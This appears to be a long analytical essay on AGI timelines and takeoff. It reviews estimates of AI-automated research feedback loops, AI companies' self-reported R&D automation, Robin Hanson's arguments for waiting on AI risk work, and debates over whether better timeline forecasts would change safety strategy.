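Prominent AI scientists and senior figures at AI companies have also taken up the subject. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Davidson and Eth. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, only thousands of researchers now work on the most advanced AI, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions.

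Dong Jing reports the paper's main estimates in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest a return to research of about 1.2 to 1.9. If research became fully automated and returns stayed in that range, AI progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is strong enough now, while Chan and colleagues ask what happens if AI takes over all the research, so their results need not conflict. With full automation, every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The last two terms of the condition then multiply to about 1, so whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research. Progress accelerates at a return of 1.2 or 1.9, while Cunningham and colleagues' rough value of 1 is exactly at the threshold.

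The main remaining disagreement is about experiments, which need computing power that extra AI researchers can't supply. If experiments accounted for half of research effort, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise effort by only about 40%. The return would then have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, which is above the whole range in the paper. This calculation ignores any gain from AI researchers becoming better as well as more numerous, and it assumes they can't learn to manage with fewer experiments. Attempts to measure how far extra labour can replace computing power in AI research have been inconclusive.

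Chan and colleagues don't claim that an intelligence explosion is under way or inevitable. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* notes that they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. The estimate of five weeks has therefore spread more widely than its evidence justifies. It assumes full automation and returns that stay high, and it uses historical data from a period when humans did the research.

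### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies have the data that would make these models more reliable, and in 2026 they began to publish some of it. Anthropic's most direct figure is that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August with only high-level human supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and an AI system could lead a quarter of projects without producing a quarter of the progress. The figures would be strong evidence that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development if they measured research effort in the economists' sense.

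Some of Anthropic's other measures are even further from research output. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code. Each engineer merges about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Neither figure measures how much of the code was worth writing. A better test compared Claude's and human researchers' choices about how to proceed with AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the models Anthropic released in 2025.

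OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. But Help Net Security reported that month that people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 per researcher. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the money, but its spending doesn't show what they have produced, and a company in a race may spend before it sees results.

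Self-reported gains call for particular caution. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved greatly, so the slowdown probably no longer holds. Programmers may well still misjudge their own speed, though, and the fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation also comes from self-reports.

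METR has tried an outside measurement using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the contest, 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% gain takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, but they made only small contributions.

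*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers one explanation. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks all the apples within its reach. The first harvest is large, but sending the same robot back achieves little, and the remaining apples need a taller robot or a person with a ladder. If this is right, a company could truthfully report a large rise in AI-led research while its agents were mostly using up the easy improvements. A single figure such as 26% can't distinguish that from a feedback loop that is getting stronger. A series of figures might, if the company also published how much the agents' work added to efficiency.

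Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could release, including how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. No public figure exists for spending on running agents. More data may not end the argument. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they can disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off even when they have the same measurements.

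## Has the subject taken too large a share of attention?

So few people work on timelines and takeoff that the subject can hardly have taken many researchers away from technical safety work. Robin Hanson's complaint in 2019 was about the attention given to AI risk as a whole. He thought it dominated the thinking of people who take the future seriously, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. His view that AI progress comes in small steps has held up fairly well, but most of his case for waiting depended on his timeline, which has fared badly.

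### Two kinds of effort

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson divides work on AI risk into two kinds. The first is solving concrete problems with existing systems, such as hacking or deepfakes. He expects this to be most of the work anyone ever does on AI, and thinks people should do it as things go wrong, the way they deal with car crashes. The second is thinking in general terms about what might go wrong with systems nobody has built yet. He says 100 people are "probably enough" for this second kind, and ten might do.

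He never wants the number to be zero, because somebody has to keep asking whether it is time to start, and only people who know the problem can judge that well. A dozen people could be fine. He could justify 100 if the work also advanced other subjects, as he thought it had in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally.

His general reasons for waiting are that people will know more later and that resources saved now can be spent then. He asks us to imagine people in the year 1000 founding a field to study nuclear war. He thinks it makes sense to build a field only when the time left before anyone needs it is roughly the time it takes to build. Engineers do study failures that never happen, for example in nuclear plants, but they work from a specific design and can ask what follows if a particular pipe bursts or strut breaks.

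He worried less about the number of researchers than about what everyone else was thinking about. He guessed that tens or hundreds of thousands of people think about the future on the side, and that a great many of them had focused on AI risk although they could do little about it. He would rather they explored other futures, including the economy of emulated brains that he had written a book about. He gave no data for these estimates, and such data would be hard to collect.

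One remark in the transcript makes his complaint look more widely shared than it was. Asya Bergal, one of the two interviewers, told him that many of the people AI Impacts had talked to agreed that AI took up too much "mind space". She later added a note saying this was wrong and that she had been thinking of private conversations.

### Effort in proportion to probability

Hanson proposes listing the possible futures and giving each one effort roughly in proportion to its probability, "with some kicker for extremity of consequences". He wants this extra effort to stay small at first, because nobody knows how extreme a scenario is until people have explored it.

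The rule follows from a simple model of diminishing returns. Suppose every doubling of the people studying a scenario adds the same amount of understanding. If $n_i$ people study scenario $i$, which has probability $p_i$, then the value of the next person is proportional to

$$\frac{p_i w_i}{n_i}$$

where $w_i$ is how much that understanding would be worth if the scenario happened. The best division of people makes this equal for every scenario, so each $n_i$ should be proportional to $p_i w_i$. If all the $w_i$ are the same, we get Hanson's rule without the addition.

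A common objection is that leverage (how much early work can change the outcome) and neglect matter as well as probability. Leverage is part of $w_i$, and it can make up for a much lower probability. If 1,000 people are divided among scenarios, the plain rule assigns 100 of them to an AI scenario with a 10% chance. But if understanding that scenario is worth five times as much as understanding the others, it should get about 357. Hanson accepts this in principle, but he thinks that estimates of leverage multiply too many uncertain guesses together to justify large adjustments. That is a good reason to distrust the factor of five, but it is also a guess that every scenario is equally worth studying.

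Neglect matters because $n_i$ should include everyone who studies the scenario, wherever they work. Suppose a future dominated by ageing populations is four times as likely as the AI scenario and otherwise equally worth studying, and 10,000 demographers work on it. The AI scenario should then have 2,500 people working on it before any more join the demographers. So a small community of futurists could reasonably spend nearly all its time on AI if other professions cover the likelier futures. Hanson measures the share of attention within that community, which is appropriate only if outsiders neglect all the scenarios about equally.

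He also doubted that AI deserved much extra attention because its consequences could be extreme. He argued that human values have changed enormously over history and that no generation has controlled what its descendants would care about. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes a later version of this argument, in which he compares fears about AI to old fears about letting in too many immigrants or giving young people too much freedom. The comparison works best for slow change. If values shifted as far in five years as they usually do in five centuries, the people alive at the start would have to live with the result and would have little time to correct it.

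He also argued that economists' models of agency problems, in which someone acts on another person's behalf but has different aims, don't predict worse problems when the agent is smarter. Some readers searched for models in which the person in charge is much less capable than the agent, and found hardly any. Economists may therefore never have studied the case that worries people about AI.

### How lumpiness decides when to start

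The probability of a scenario also depends on when we ask, and this is where lumpiness comes in. Suppose human-level AI needs a certain number of equally hard steps, each of which could happen in any year with the same chance, and that the average wait is 200 years in total. If there is only one step, there is a 0.5% chance of finishing every year, starting with the next one. Hanson thinks that is high enough to justify early work, because nobody would get any warning. More steps change the picture quickly:

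| Steps needed | Typical spread around 200 years | Chance of arrival within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | Practically zero |

The last row matches Hanson's description of smooth progress, in which AI takes about 10% more or less time than expected. People can then see it coming, and they lose little by waiting.

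But the table assumes an average wait of 200 years. If it is really 20 years, the hundred-step version will almost certainly finish between 16 and 24 years from now. Small steps rule out a surprise only for someone who knows roughly how many are left and how fast people are taking them, and Hanson thought he knew enough about both.

#### The evidence for small steps

His best measure of lumpiness is citations. In every field, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is about the same in mathematics as elsewhere. He thinks other innovation is similar. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works.

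He expects intelligence, too, to consist of many specialised tools. A program may have 100,000 lines of code and spend 90% of its running time on 100 of them, but it still needs the rest. AI Impacts' study of past technologies broadly supports him, since it found that large jumps happen but are uncommon.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson says two big lumps in a row, or unusually lumpy citations in recent machine-learning research, could change his mind. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who had asked whether anyone would find out Hanson's theory was wrong before the world ended. The citation test is a fairly good answer because anyone can run it now.

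The spread of citations may be the wrong test, however. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview*, the most detailed reply to Hanson, uses the Poincaré conjecture as a counterexample. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody had known whether they were on the right track or how far they were from a proof. Mathematics has the same spread of citations as other fields, so outsiders can't use the spread to judge how close a particular result is. Citations also come mostly from academia, so they wouldn't reflect work that companies keep secret.

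One of Hanson's own examples suggests that small steps can also have sudden effects. He believes human brains have nearly the same structure as chimpanzee brains, with modest improvements in watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements. Those improvements were enough for people to start accumulating culture, and the species then advanced rapidly. The reply describes a similar possibility for AI, in which one version of a system might get little out of the books, software, spare computers and human helpers around it, while the next, slightly better version can use them all.

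### Reasons to start early without a sudden takeoff

Hanson calls a sudden takeoff that starts with one small system "foom". In his blog post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he argued that foom was still the main reason for society to already worry about AI, and that hardly anyone was discussing how likely it was. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he argues that foom is unlikely because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. If foom were both unlikely and the main reason to worry now, most early work on AI risk would lack a justification.

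The other interviews AI Impacts held in 2019 are evidence against the first claim. Like Hanson, interviewees Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Ernest Davis all seemed to expect AI to advance without a discontinuity. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance, according to the reply to Hanson. Shah thought there was a 90% chance that AI would be safe without extra effort, which leaves a 10% chance that it wouldn't. Gleave saw value in laying the foundations of the field. AI Impacts had picked these people because they were relatively optimistic, so the five interviews are weak evidence of what most researchers believed, but they show that someone can reject foom and still have reasons to work on safety early.

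*Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* sets out some of those reasons. One is that people can see a problem without knowing how to fix it. Suppose AI grows more capable over a decade or two, and accidents with systems that people can't control get worse each year. People try fixes, but some fail and others make the AI less useful, so developers carry on with the more powerful designs. If learning to make the AI safe takes five years longer than building it, gradual progress is dangerous too. Hanson's example of car crashes is reassuring because most crashes are small and engineers can usually work out what caused them, but nobody knows whether accidents with advanced AI will be like that.

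A second reason is that early research choices affect which kind of AI gets built. People can drop a line of research fairly easily while it is decades from working, but once working code is public it is very hard to stop everyone from running it. This argument fits the exception Hanson allows for early leverage. However, researchers would have to recognise a dangerous design decades in advance, which is difficult, and Hanson doubts that anyone can do so from an abstract description.

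The third reason is that some problems can be worked on now and won't get easier as AI improves, such as how to make systems trained by today's methods safe. Bergal put a version of this argument to Hanson by describing Christiano's research, which assumes that advanced AI will look much like current systems. Hanson replied that he had no objection to the strategy if human-level AI came from current techniques within 20 years, but he thought that unlikely. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when human-level AI will arrive, as Bergal (2019) also said when introducing the interview.

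### Crying wolf

Hanson's other worry depends less directly on when AI arrives. He points out that enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time for space colonisation is now, and that people have learned to ignore them. He expects the public to learn to ignore warnings about AI risk too, and so to dismiss them when they are finally right. Computer security has avoided this because its experts don't have 100,000 fans repeating their warnings without the caveats.

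The reply to Hanson reports a different experience. In nearly everything its author had read in favour of AI safety work, the writers were careful to say that nobody knows when AGI will come. The author also admits it was an open secret that many people working full time on the problem expected AGI fairly soon, often within 10 or 20 years.

Caveats may not help much. Someone who correctly gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each decade will seem to have been wrong after nine decades out of ten. Forecasters are especially exposed to this because people remember the date in a forecast and can see when it has passed. How much credibility they lose is unclear, as nobody in the debate offers a measurement. Sceptics can lose credibility too, if AI arrives long before they said it could.

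### "At least a century" against the record

Hanson's method goes back to 2012. He distrusted survey answers about when AI will arrive, because they changed so much with the wording of the question. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own area had come in 20 years. If the answer is a tenth of the way, the rest will take 180 years at the same pace.

Hanson was right that the survey answers were inconsistent, and they still are. But in 2019 he presented a wait of at least a century for AGI as the likely outcome, and that now looks very unlikely. It hasn't been ruled out, since the century runs to 2119 and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel leaves a 20% chance that most of the panel won't agree AGI exists by 2100. Published AI researchers, though, gave 2042 as their 50% date in the latest AI Impacts survey, and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened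 with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. The cautious position has moved as well. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord says that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, which in 2019 would have sounded like a warning that it might come soon.

AI has improved a lot without the large, sudden jumps that would have refuted Hanson's theory of innovation. METR's time horizon rose on a fairly steady exponential trend, and even AlexNet was a jump of less than ten years' progress. Hanson seems to have been roughly right about the size of the steps but wrong about how fast they would come.

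Part of the mistake was assuming a constant pace. He told AI Impacts that if it had taken many years to get halfway, the other half was unlikely to take only five. That is true at a steady pace, but a quantity that doubles every seven months reaches half its target only seven months before it reaches the whole, however long the first half took. The time horizon doesn't measure the distance to human-level AI, so we can't use this arithmetic directly to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. But the arithmetic does show why a 20-year average can be a poor guide to the next 20 years.

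In the interview Hanson also recalled a blog post by someone else, written soon after the Go program AlphaGo succeeded. It argued that progress at Go looked unusually fast when plotted against time, but normal when plotted against the computing power used. Hanson thought this was relevant to lumpiness, and it does count against a jump. It is also a reason to distrust forecasts based on past years, because companies can increase their spending on computing power very quickly. Hanson answered that computing power isn't enough, because computers had long passed the cockroach in raw power and still no machine could do everything a cockroach does. He granted that with enough computing power, a learning algorithm might find the missing software by itself, but in 2019 he thought the methods of the day were far from that.

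His comparison with earlier AI booms has weakened for a similar reason. He said that people in those booms pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations. The present boom also has many paying customers. 80,000 Hours puts Anthropic's annualised revenue growth at 8,400%. A few demonstrations wouldn't produce that rate, though no company could sustain it for long.

Hanson could still say that software tasks leave out the many small, messy skills that let an animal survive. He wanted to see an artificial insect cope with predators and parasites in a complicated world, and METR's tasks don't test anything like that. He may be right that intelligence consists mostly of such skills, but his belief that no easy learning algorithm could find them now looks doubtful.

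In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) restated the case for waiting. He called himself a relative sceptic from the early days of the debate and complained that nobody in it had engaged with him for years. He posted this in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show whether later progress has changed his mind.

### Hanson's rules with a nearer date

Without Hanson's century-long timeline, his own principles lead to a different conclusion. He wanted people to start building a field about as many years before they need it as it takes to build. If we take 2042 as the date, people building the field in 2019 had 23 years. Training a generation of researchers and setting up institutions for them could easily take 10 or 20 years, so 2019 was probably about the right time to start.

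The proportionality rule still applies, but it now supports giving AI more attention. The panel's median forecasts imply about a 60% chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists by 2065. By that rule, people who care about the next 40 years should give more than half their attention to futures with human-level AI. That subject is broader than AI risk, since it includes futures in which the technology works as intended and the hard questions are about wealth or political power. Hanson's complaint may still be fair if most of the attention goes to a single story about AI escaping human control.

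He had also asked for a book in which AI risk was one chapter out of twenty. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) comes close. AI takes up about a quarter of one of its eight chapters.

By his principles, timelines research is surprisingly worthwhile, even if AI arrives when he expected. In the interview he asked for better data on how lumpy AI progress is, and for experiments on how much a system's architecture matters compared with the work people put into it. A design that improves performance by 10% hardly affects when AI arrives, but one that improves it a hundredfold could suddenly put one group far ahead. He also wanted experts to list the obstacles AI had overcome and those that remained, and he suggested a tracking system to alert people when the time for serious work was near.

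He had started some of this work himself, using ratings of how automated about 800 American job categories were. In 20 years of data, the features that predict automation had hardly changed, and greater automation of a job had almost no effect on its wages or employment. He thought a break in those patterns would be one sign that AI was starting to matter.

Probably 20 to 80 people work on timelines and takeoff, which is within Hanson's limit of 100 people thinking about AI in the abstract. At the upper end, they would leave little room for anyone else doing abstract work. But many of those 80 measure what existing AI systems can do, which Hanson would probably count as concrete work, and he set no limit on that.

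## Would better timelines change what anyone does?

A better forecast of when AGI will arrive would change some decisions about AI safety, but most of the work would go on as before. It would help most with choices between a quick project and a slow one of similar value, and with very expensive projects that make sense only if AGI is close. Forecasts can also persuade people that AI deserves attention, though a rough forecast probably does that about as well as a precise one. Cases where a forecast changed someone's plan are hard to document, and in some the new plan seems to have been worse.

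### The case against more timelines research

Brundage, whose guess about person-years appears above, made the fullest skeptical case in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022). He questioned the value of further timeline research, and of staking a career on it or spending much of one's time discussing dates. He had done some of this research himself and didn't want it to stop.

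Brundage thought there had been two good reasons to start working on AI timelines: to inform decisions, and to collect evidence that AGI was a sensible thing to talk about. By 2022 researchers had largely achieved the second aim. In surveys, AI researchers treated AGI this century as plausible. Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, had written a book that took it seriously, and several government reports mentioned it without scorn. Brundage expected that slightly more evidence wouldn't persuade anyone who was still unconvinced. He didn't mind much, because governments often act without a consensus.

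Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues at OpenAI were confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images. They were right, but knowing it in advance didn't help them prepare very much. People still had to study each system's risks, some of which nobody could have anticipated, coordinate with other organisations, and alert those who had ignored the earlier forecasts. All of this required people to be there when the systems existed.

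This is a version of a dilemma that David Collingridge described for technology in general. Early on, people know too little to govern a technology well, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. Collingridge recommended policies that governments can reverse. Forecasters hope to escape the dilemma by learning more in advance, but Brundage thought this would work only up to a point.

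He mainly argued that the right actions are mostly the same across plausible dates. Whether AGI is near or fairly far off, companies need better risk assessment and more coordination, governments need competent staff and serious regulation, and somebody has to do basic safety research. He accepted that people should plan differently for AGI in one year than for AGI in a hundred, but he rarely saw a realistic difference in dates lead to a different conclusion. He gave less weight to two other reasons: he had seldom needed a more confident date in about ten years of AI policy work, and a community that spends heavily on speculation may damage its reputation.

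One commenter replied that Brundage's goals may not depend on when AGI arrives, but specific actions often do. Getting capable people into government is a good idea whenever that happens. But a policy career does most of its good late, while a career in technical research can contribute sooner, so a graduate choosing between them has a reason to care about timelines. The commenter reported saying "it all depends on AI timelines" in such conversations about once a week.

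#### Did Brundage take it back?

A LessWrong copy of Brundage's essay begins with "I no longer stand by this post", but Brundage probably didn't write that. The copy is a link post, in which a user shares something from another site, and the line doesn't appear in the version Brundage published on the Effective Altruism Forum. The copy also includes a note withdrawing support for "Ajeya's report", Ajeya Cotra's study based on biological anchors. Brundage's essay never mentions Cotra by name, so the note is probably the reposter's correction to their own remarks.

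Brundage later changed his mind. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, published in October 2024, he argued that most policymakers won't act unless they think a situation is urgent, so somebody has to give them credible evidence that it is. He compared AI to COVID, which arrived after years of warnings about pandemic preparedness. He wanted more work on measuring AI capabilities and extrapolating from the results, and he put forecasting first on his list of research interests.

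But he still thought that many of the right policies didn't depend much on the exact date. He gave up his view that forecasts would persuade few more people, so his reversal is only weak evidence that better timelines would change plans.

In 2022 he had listed three kinds of evidence that would change his mind:

- past cases in which people sensibly changed their plans because of timelines work, and couldn't have justified the change from what was already known
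- realistic examples of dates within a plausible range leading to very different policies
- timelines work that greatly helped with the other work he considered valuable

He mentioned none of these in 2024. He also worried that forecasting might become very rigorous and policymakers would still respond slowly.

### Choosing what to research

The month after Brundage's essay, johnswentworth (2022) made a narrower claim in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*. He estimated that a team needs at most 18 months to build, test and deploy the best current idea for alignment. If AGI is further away than that, he argued, researchers should look for better ideas and a deeper understanding, and it makes little difference whether they have ten years or a hundred.

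For training people, he put the limit at about five years. A mentor might have to choose between a brilliant beginner who needs three to five years of study and an experienced person who can help immediately but won't improve much. AGI timelines affect that choice only if AGI might arrive before the beginner is ready.

A safety researcher who replied to Brundage's essay would plan quite differently depending on how much time was left. With five years, this researcher would scale up the most promising existing methods, despite their faults. With ten, they would prioritize new concepts that others could scale up later, and with twenty, mentoring and building the field. On this view the ratio between the dates matters, so the difference between 5 and 10 years is important but the difference between 20 and 25 is not. The researcher guessed that a quarter to a half of safety researchers would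 find better timelines similarly useful.

Johnswentworth and one of his critics disagree about whether some research is worth starting only if there is plenty of time. The critic suggested work on defining agency, which might prove very useful, but only after years. Johnswentworth answered that good foundational work solves problems that hold back many approaches at once, so it should produce useful results along the way. His own work on abstraction, for example, began with the theory of agents and may help with interpretability. If most good research is like that, researchers can ignore timelines more often.

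Timelines may also indicate what kind of AI to prepare for. Daniel Paleka pointed out that if AGI comes within ten years, the first dangerous systems are more likely to resemble current ones. Interpretability methods for transformers, the design behind today's language models, might fail completely on a different design. In reply, johnswentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought people should study it directly instead of using the date as a proxy. Adam Jermyn gave an example of timing affecting the design. If humanity lost the ability to make computer chips, AGI would take much longer, giving researchers time to invent new designs.

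The argument that dates don't matter has weakened since 2022 because it relied on most forecasters being very confident that AGI was more than 18 months away. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives about a 10% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within a year, and about a 28% chance that it will do so by the end of the current US presidential term in January 2029. Many experts expect it later, but by johnswentworth's own test, the dates are now close enough to affect what researchers do and whom they train.

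### When a forecast reverses a choice

The researcher Carl Shulman made two objections in the comments on Brundage's essay. One concerns projects so expensive that they could use up most of the money available to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their time and donations. The value of such a project is proportional to the chance that AGI arrives in time for it to matter, so a funder should be willing to pay twice as much if the chance doubles. Suppose a project costs $1 billion and would be worth $8 billion if AGI arrived within ten years, but nothing otherwise. At a 10% chance it is worth $0.8 billion and the funder should refuse, but at 20% it is worth $1.6 billion and the funder should pay.

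Shulman's examples were funding a preferred AI company at the frontier, investing in chip production, and spending on American politics. Brundage said he would probably mention these as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the essay, although he thought backing a company could also make sense if timelines were longer. If backing a company was a bad idea, he expected the reason to be something other than timing, such as making competition between companies worse.

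Another commenter had assumed that Shulman meant buying most of the new high-end chips, and johnswentworth responded to that plan. He expected chip makers to raise prices within months and production within about two years, and new companies to enter the market within about five. Buying up chips would therefore be a clearly good idea only if AGI were about five years away or less. His argument limits Shulman's point but also supports it, because a multi-billion-dollar decision would depend on when AGI arrives.

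Shulman's other objection was that early AGI reduces the value of slow projects. If the median date for AGI is 20 years away, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important as it would otherwise be, because AGI will probably come first.

#### A ten-year project under two forecasts

Suppose someone has to choose between a quick project that takes two years and a slow one that takes ten. Each is worth its full value if it finishes before AGI arrives, and nothing if it doesn't. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year it hasn't arrived yet, and the median wait is $m$ years, then the chance that a project taking $t$ years finishes in time is

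$$2^{-t/m}.$$

Under an early forecast, with a median of 5 years, the quick project has a 76% chance of finishing in time and the slow one has a 25% chance. Under a late forecast, with a median of 20 years, the chances are 93% and 71%. The next table gives the expected value of each project if the quick one is worth 100 when it succeeds.

| Value of slow project if it succeeds | Early forecast: slow / quick | Late forecast: slow / quick | Better choice |
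|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 / 76 | 85 / 93 | Quick under both |
| 200 | 50 / 76 | 141 / 93 | Depends on the forecast |
| 500 | 125 / 76 | 354 / 93 | Slow under both |

The forecast reverses the choice only if the slow project is between about 1.3 and 3 times as valuable as the quick one. Outside that range, even a fourfold difference in the median date doesn't affect which project to choose.

We can also calculate the value of knowing which forecast is right. In the middle row, if the two forecasts seem equally likely, the slow project is the better choice, with an average value of 96 against 85 for the quick one. Someone who knew for certain which forecast was right would choose the quick project in one case and the slow one in the other, for an average of 109. Certainty is therefore worth 13, or about 13% of the value of choosing the slow project without it.

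Real forecasters are less reliable, and the value of their advice falls quickly. A forecaster who is right 70% of the time adds only about 2. One who is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because the slow project remains the better choice whatever she predicts. So an informative forecast can still be useless for a particular decision. If the decision involves billions of dollars, though, 2% is a lot of money, which is why Shulman's examples matter more than most career choices.

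The result also depends on the assumption that an unfinished project is worth nothing. In April 2025 the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most capable AI models, complained that people treat their median date as a deadline in this way. A project usually does some good before it ends, and there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after the median. If both projects in the middle row delivered their value evenly over time, the slow one would be worth 108 and the quick one 87 under the early forecast. The slow one would then be better under both forecasts, so the choice between them would no longer depend on the date.

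More broadly, she advised people to choose work that makes sense for many possible AGI dates and to talk less about timelines. She thought a strategy was too fragile if people changed it whenever a new model came out. One person replied that people do plan too much around a single median year, but that a narrower range of dates would still be very useful. This is true even for her own campaign. Her demand for a pause may be the same whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, but with fifteen years the campaign would have time to train organisers and build local groups before it needs to win.

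### Planning for a wide range of dates

In a 2026 essay, Toby Ord says everyone should have "broad timelines", meaning a probability distribution spread over many years, because informed people disagree so much. He thinks it is a mistake to pick a side in the debate between short and long timelines. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

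Even people famous for short timelines are very uncertain about them. Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will match top human experts peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030, but it leaves more than a 10% chance that this won't happen until after 2050. Ord imagines a sensible policymaker concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks this is a better summary than "four years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

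Ord argues against choosing whichever credible date is convenient or waiting until the experts agree, as some officials may do. He compares an official who picks a convenient date to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because it probably won't. He objects to waiting because he expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already transforming the world, when only crude responses will be left.

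If he is right about that, forecasters can't do much to narrow the range, let alone provide the perfect knowledge in the example above. They can still be useful by stopping people from acting on a range that is too narrow.

Ord applied this to his own plans. After *The Precipice* came out, he had thought there was no time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the risk of being too late reduces a new book's expected value by only about a fifth. He accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which favours quick work and in some cases matters more than the risk of being late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines.

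#### Has the field hedged too far towards early AGI?

Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival. He thinks people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to see everything the field is doing.

Some readers disagreed. One, who put a 50% chance on AI fully automating AI research within five years, argued that most people should focus on short timelines because their work has more influence if AGI comes soon. He said it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's, and that the risk is probably higher if AGI comes soon. He also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI came late, more so than work aimed at long timelines would if AGI came early.

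We can combine this with Ord's numbers. If there is a 20% chance of early AGI, and an hour of work does four times as much good in that case, early AGI deserves as much effort as all the later possibilities together ($0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$). If the chance is 50%, it deserves half the effort even if an hour of work does the same amount of good either way. A better forecast would therefore settle part of the dispute, but it is just as important to know how much more good an hour of work does if AGI comes early, and we can't learn that from a forecast of dates.

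Another critic thought the field was hedging badly, with too much work on solving alignment and too little on delaying AGI, even though alignment research is less likely to succeed in time if AGI is close. He added that people who study other problems AI might cause almost never ask how to solve them under short timelines. This objection is compatible with Ord's, because the field could be betting on AGI arriving early in one subject and ignoring that possibility in another. McAleese's tables can't settle this because they sort organisations by subject, not by the date they are preparing for.

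### Policy and recruitment

When johnswentworth claimed that timelines hardly matter for choosing alignment research, Zach Stein-Perlman replied that people in policy find them useful for setting priorities. Stein-Perlman didn't answer when asked which decisions he meant, but another commenter, Steven Byrnes, pointed to Shulman's comments. Those are mostly about how much money to spend, so they don't explain how timelines affect the everyday decisions of policy staff.

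Ord's essay contains a better example, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. They limit Chinese companies' computing power in the short run, but they also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the restrictions could therefore help the United States stay ahead, but if it arrives in 2035, they could leave the United States behind. Both years are well within the range that experts find credible, so this seems to be the kind of example Brundage asked for in 2022. China's success in building a chip industry is still uncertain, and may matter as much as the date.

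Timelines also affect how groups recruit. A commenter on Brundage's essay suggested looking for very promising technical researchers if AGI will come early, and building policy expertise if the wait is moderate. Projects for high-school students look less attractive if AGI is under ten years away, since few of them would have started their careers by then.

Forecasts may bring people into the field. Ivan Vendrov, replying to johnswentworth, thought this was why timelines had received so much attention. He argued that the date decides whether many people work on AI safety at all, and that these people far outnumber the alignment researchers choosing a project. He thought clear, robust models showing that AGI could come soon were a good way to convince them. One of Brundage's readers reported that friends who had been unconcerned about AI found such forecasts, including Cotra's, more convincing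 than descriptions of the alignment problem.

These are anecdotes, and others point the opposite way. The leader of PauseAI US has found that timelines frighten newcomers and tempt sceptics to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Brundage argued in 2022 that AI's abilities were already alarming enough to persuade people. Researchers could run a controlled comparison fairly cheaply by showing one group a forecast and another a demonstration of what AI can do, then seeing how many people in each apply for a training course.

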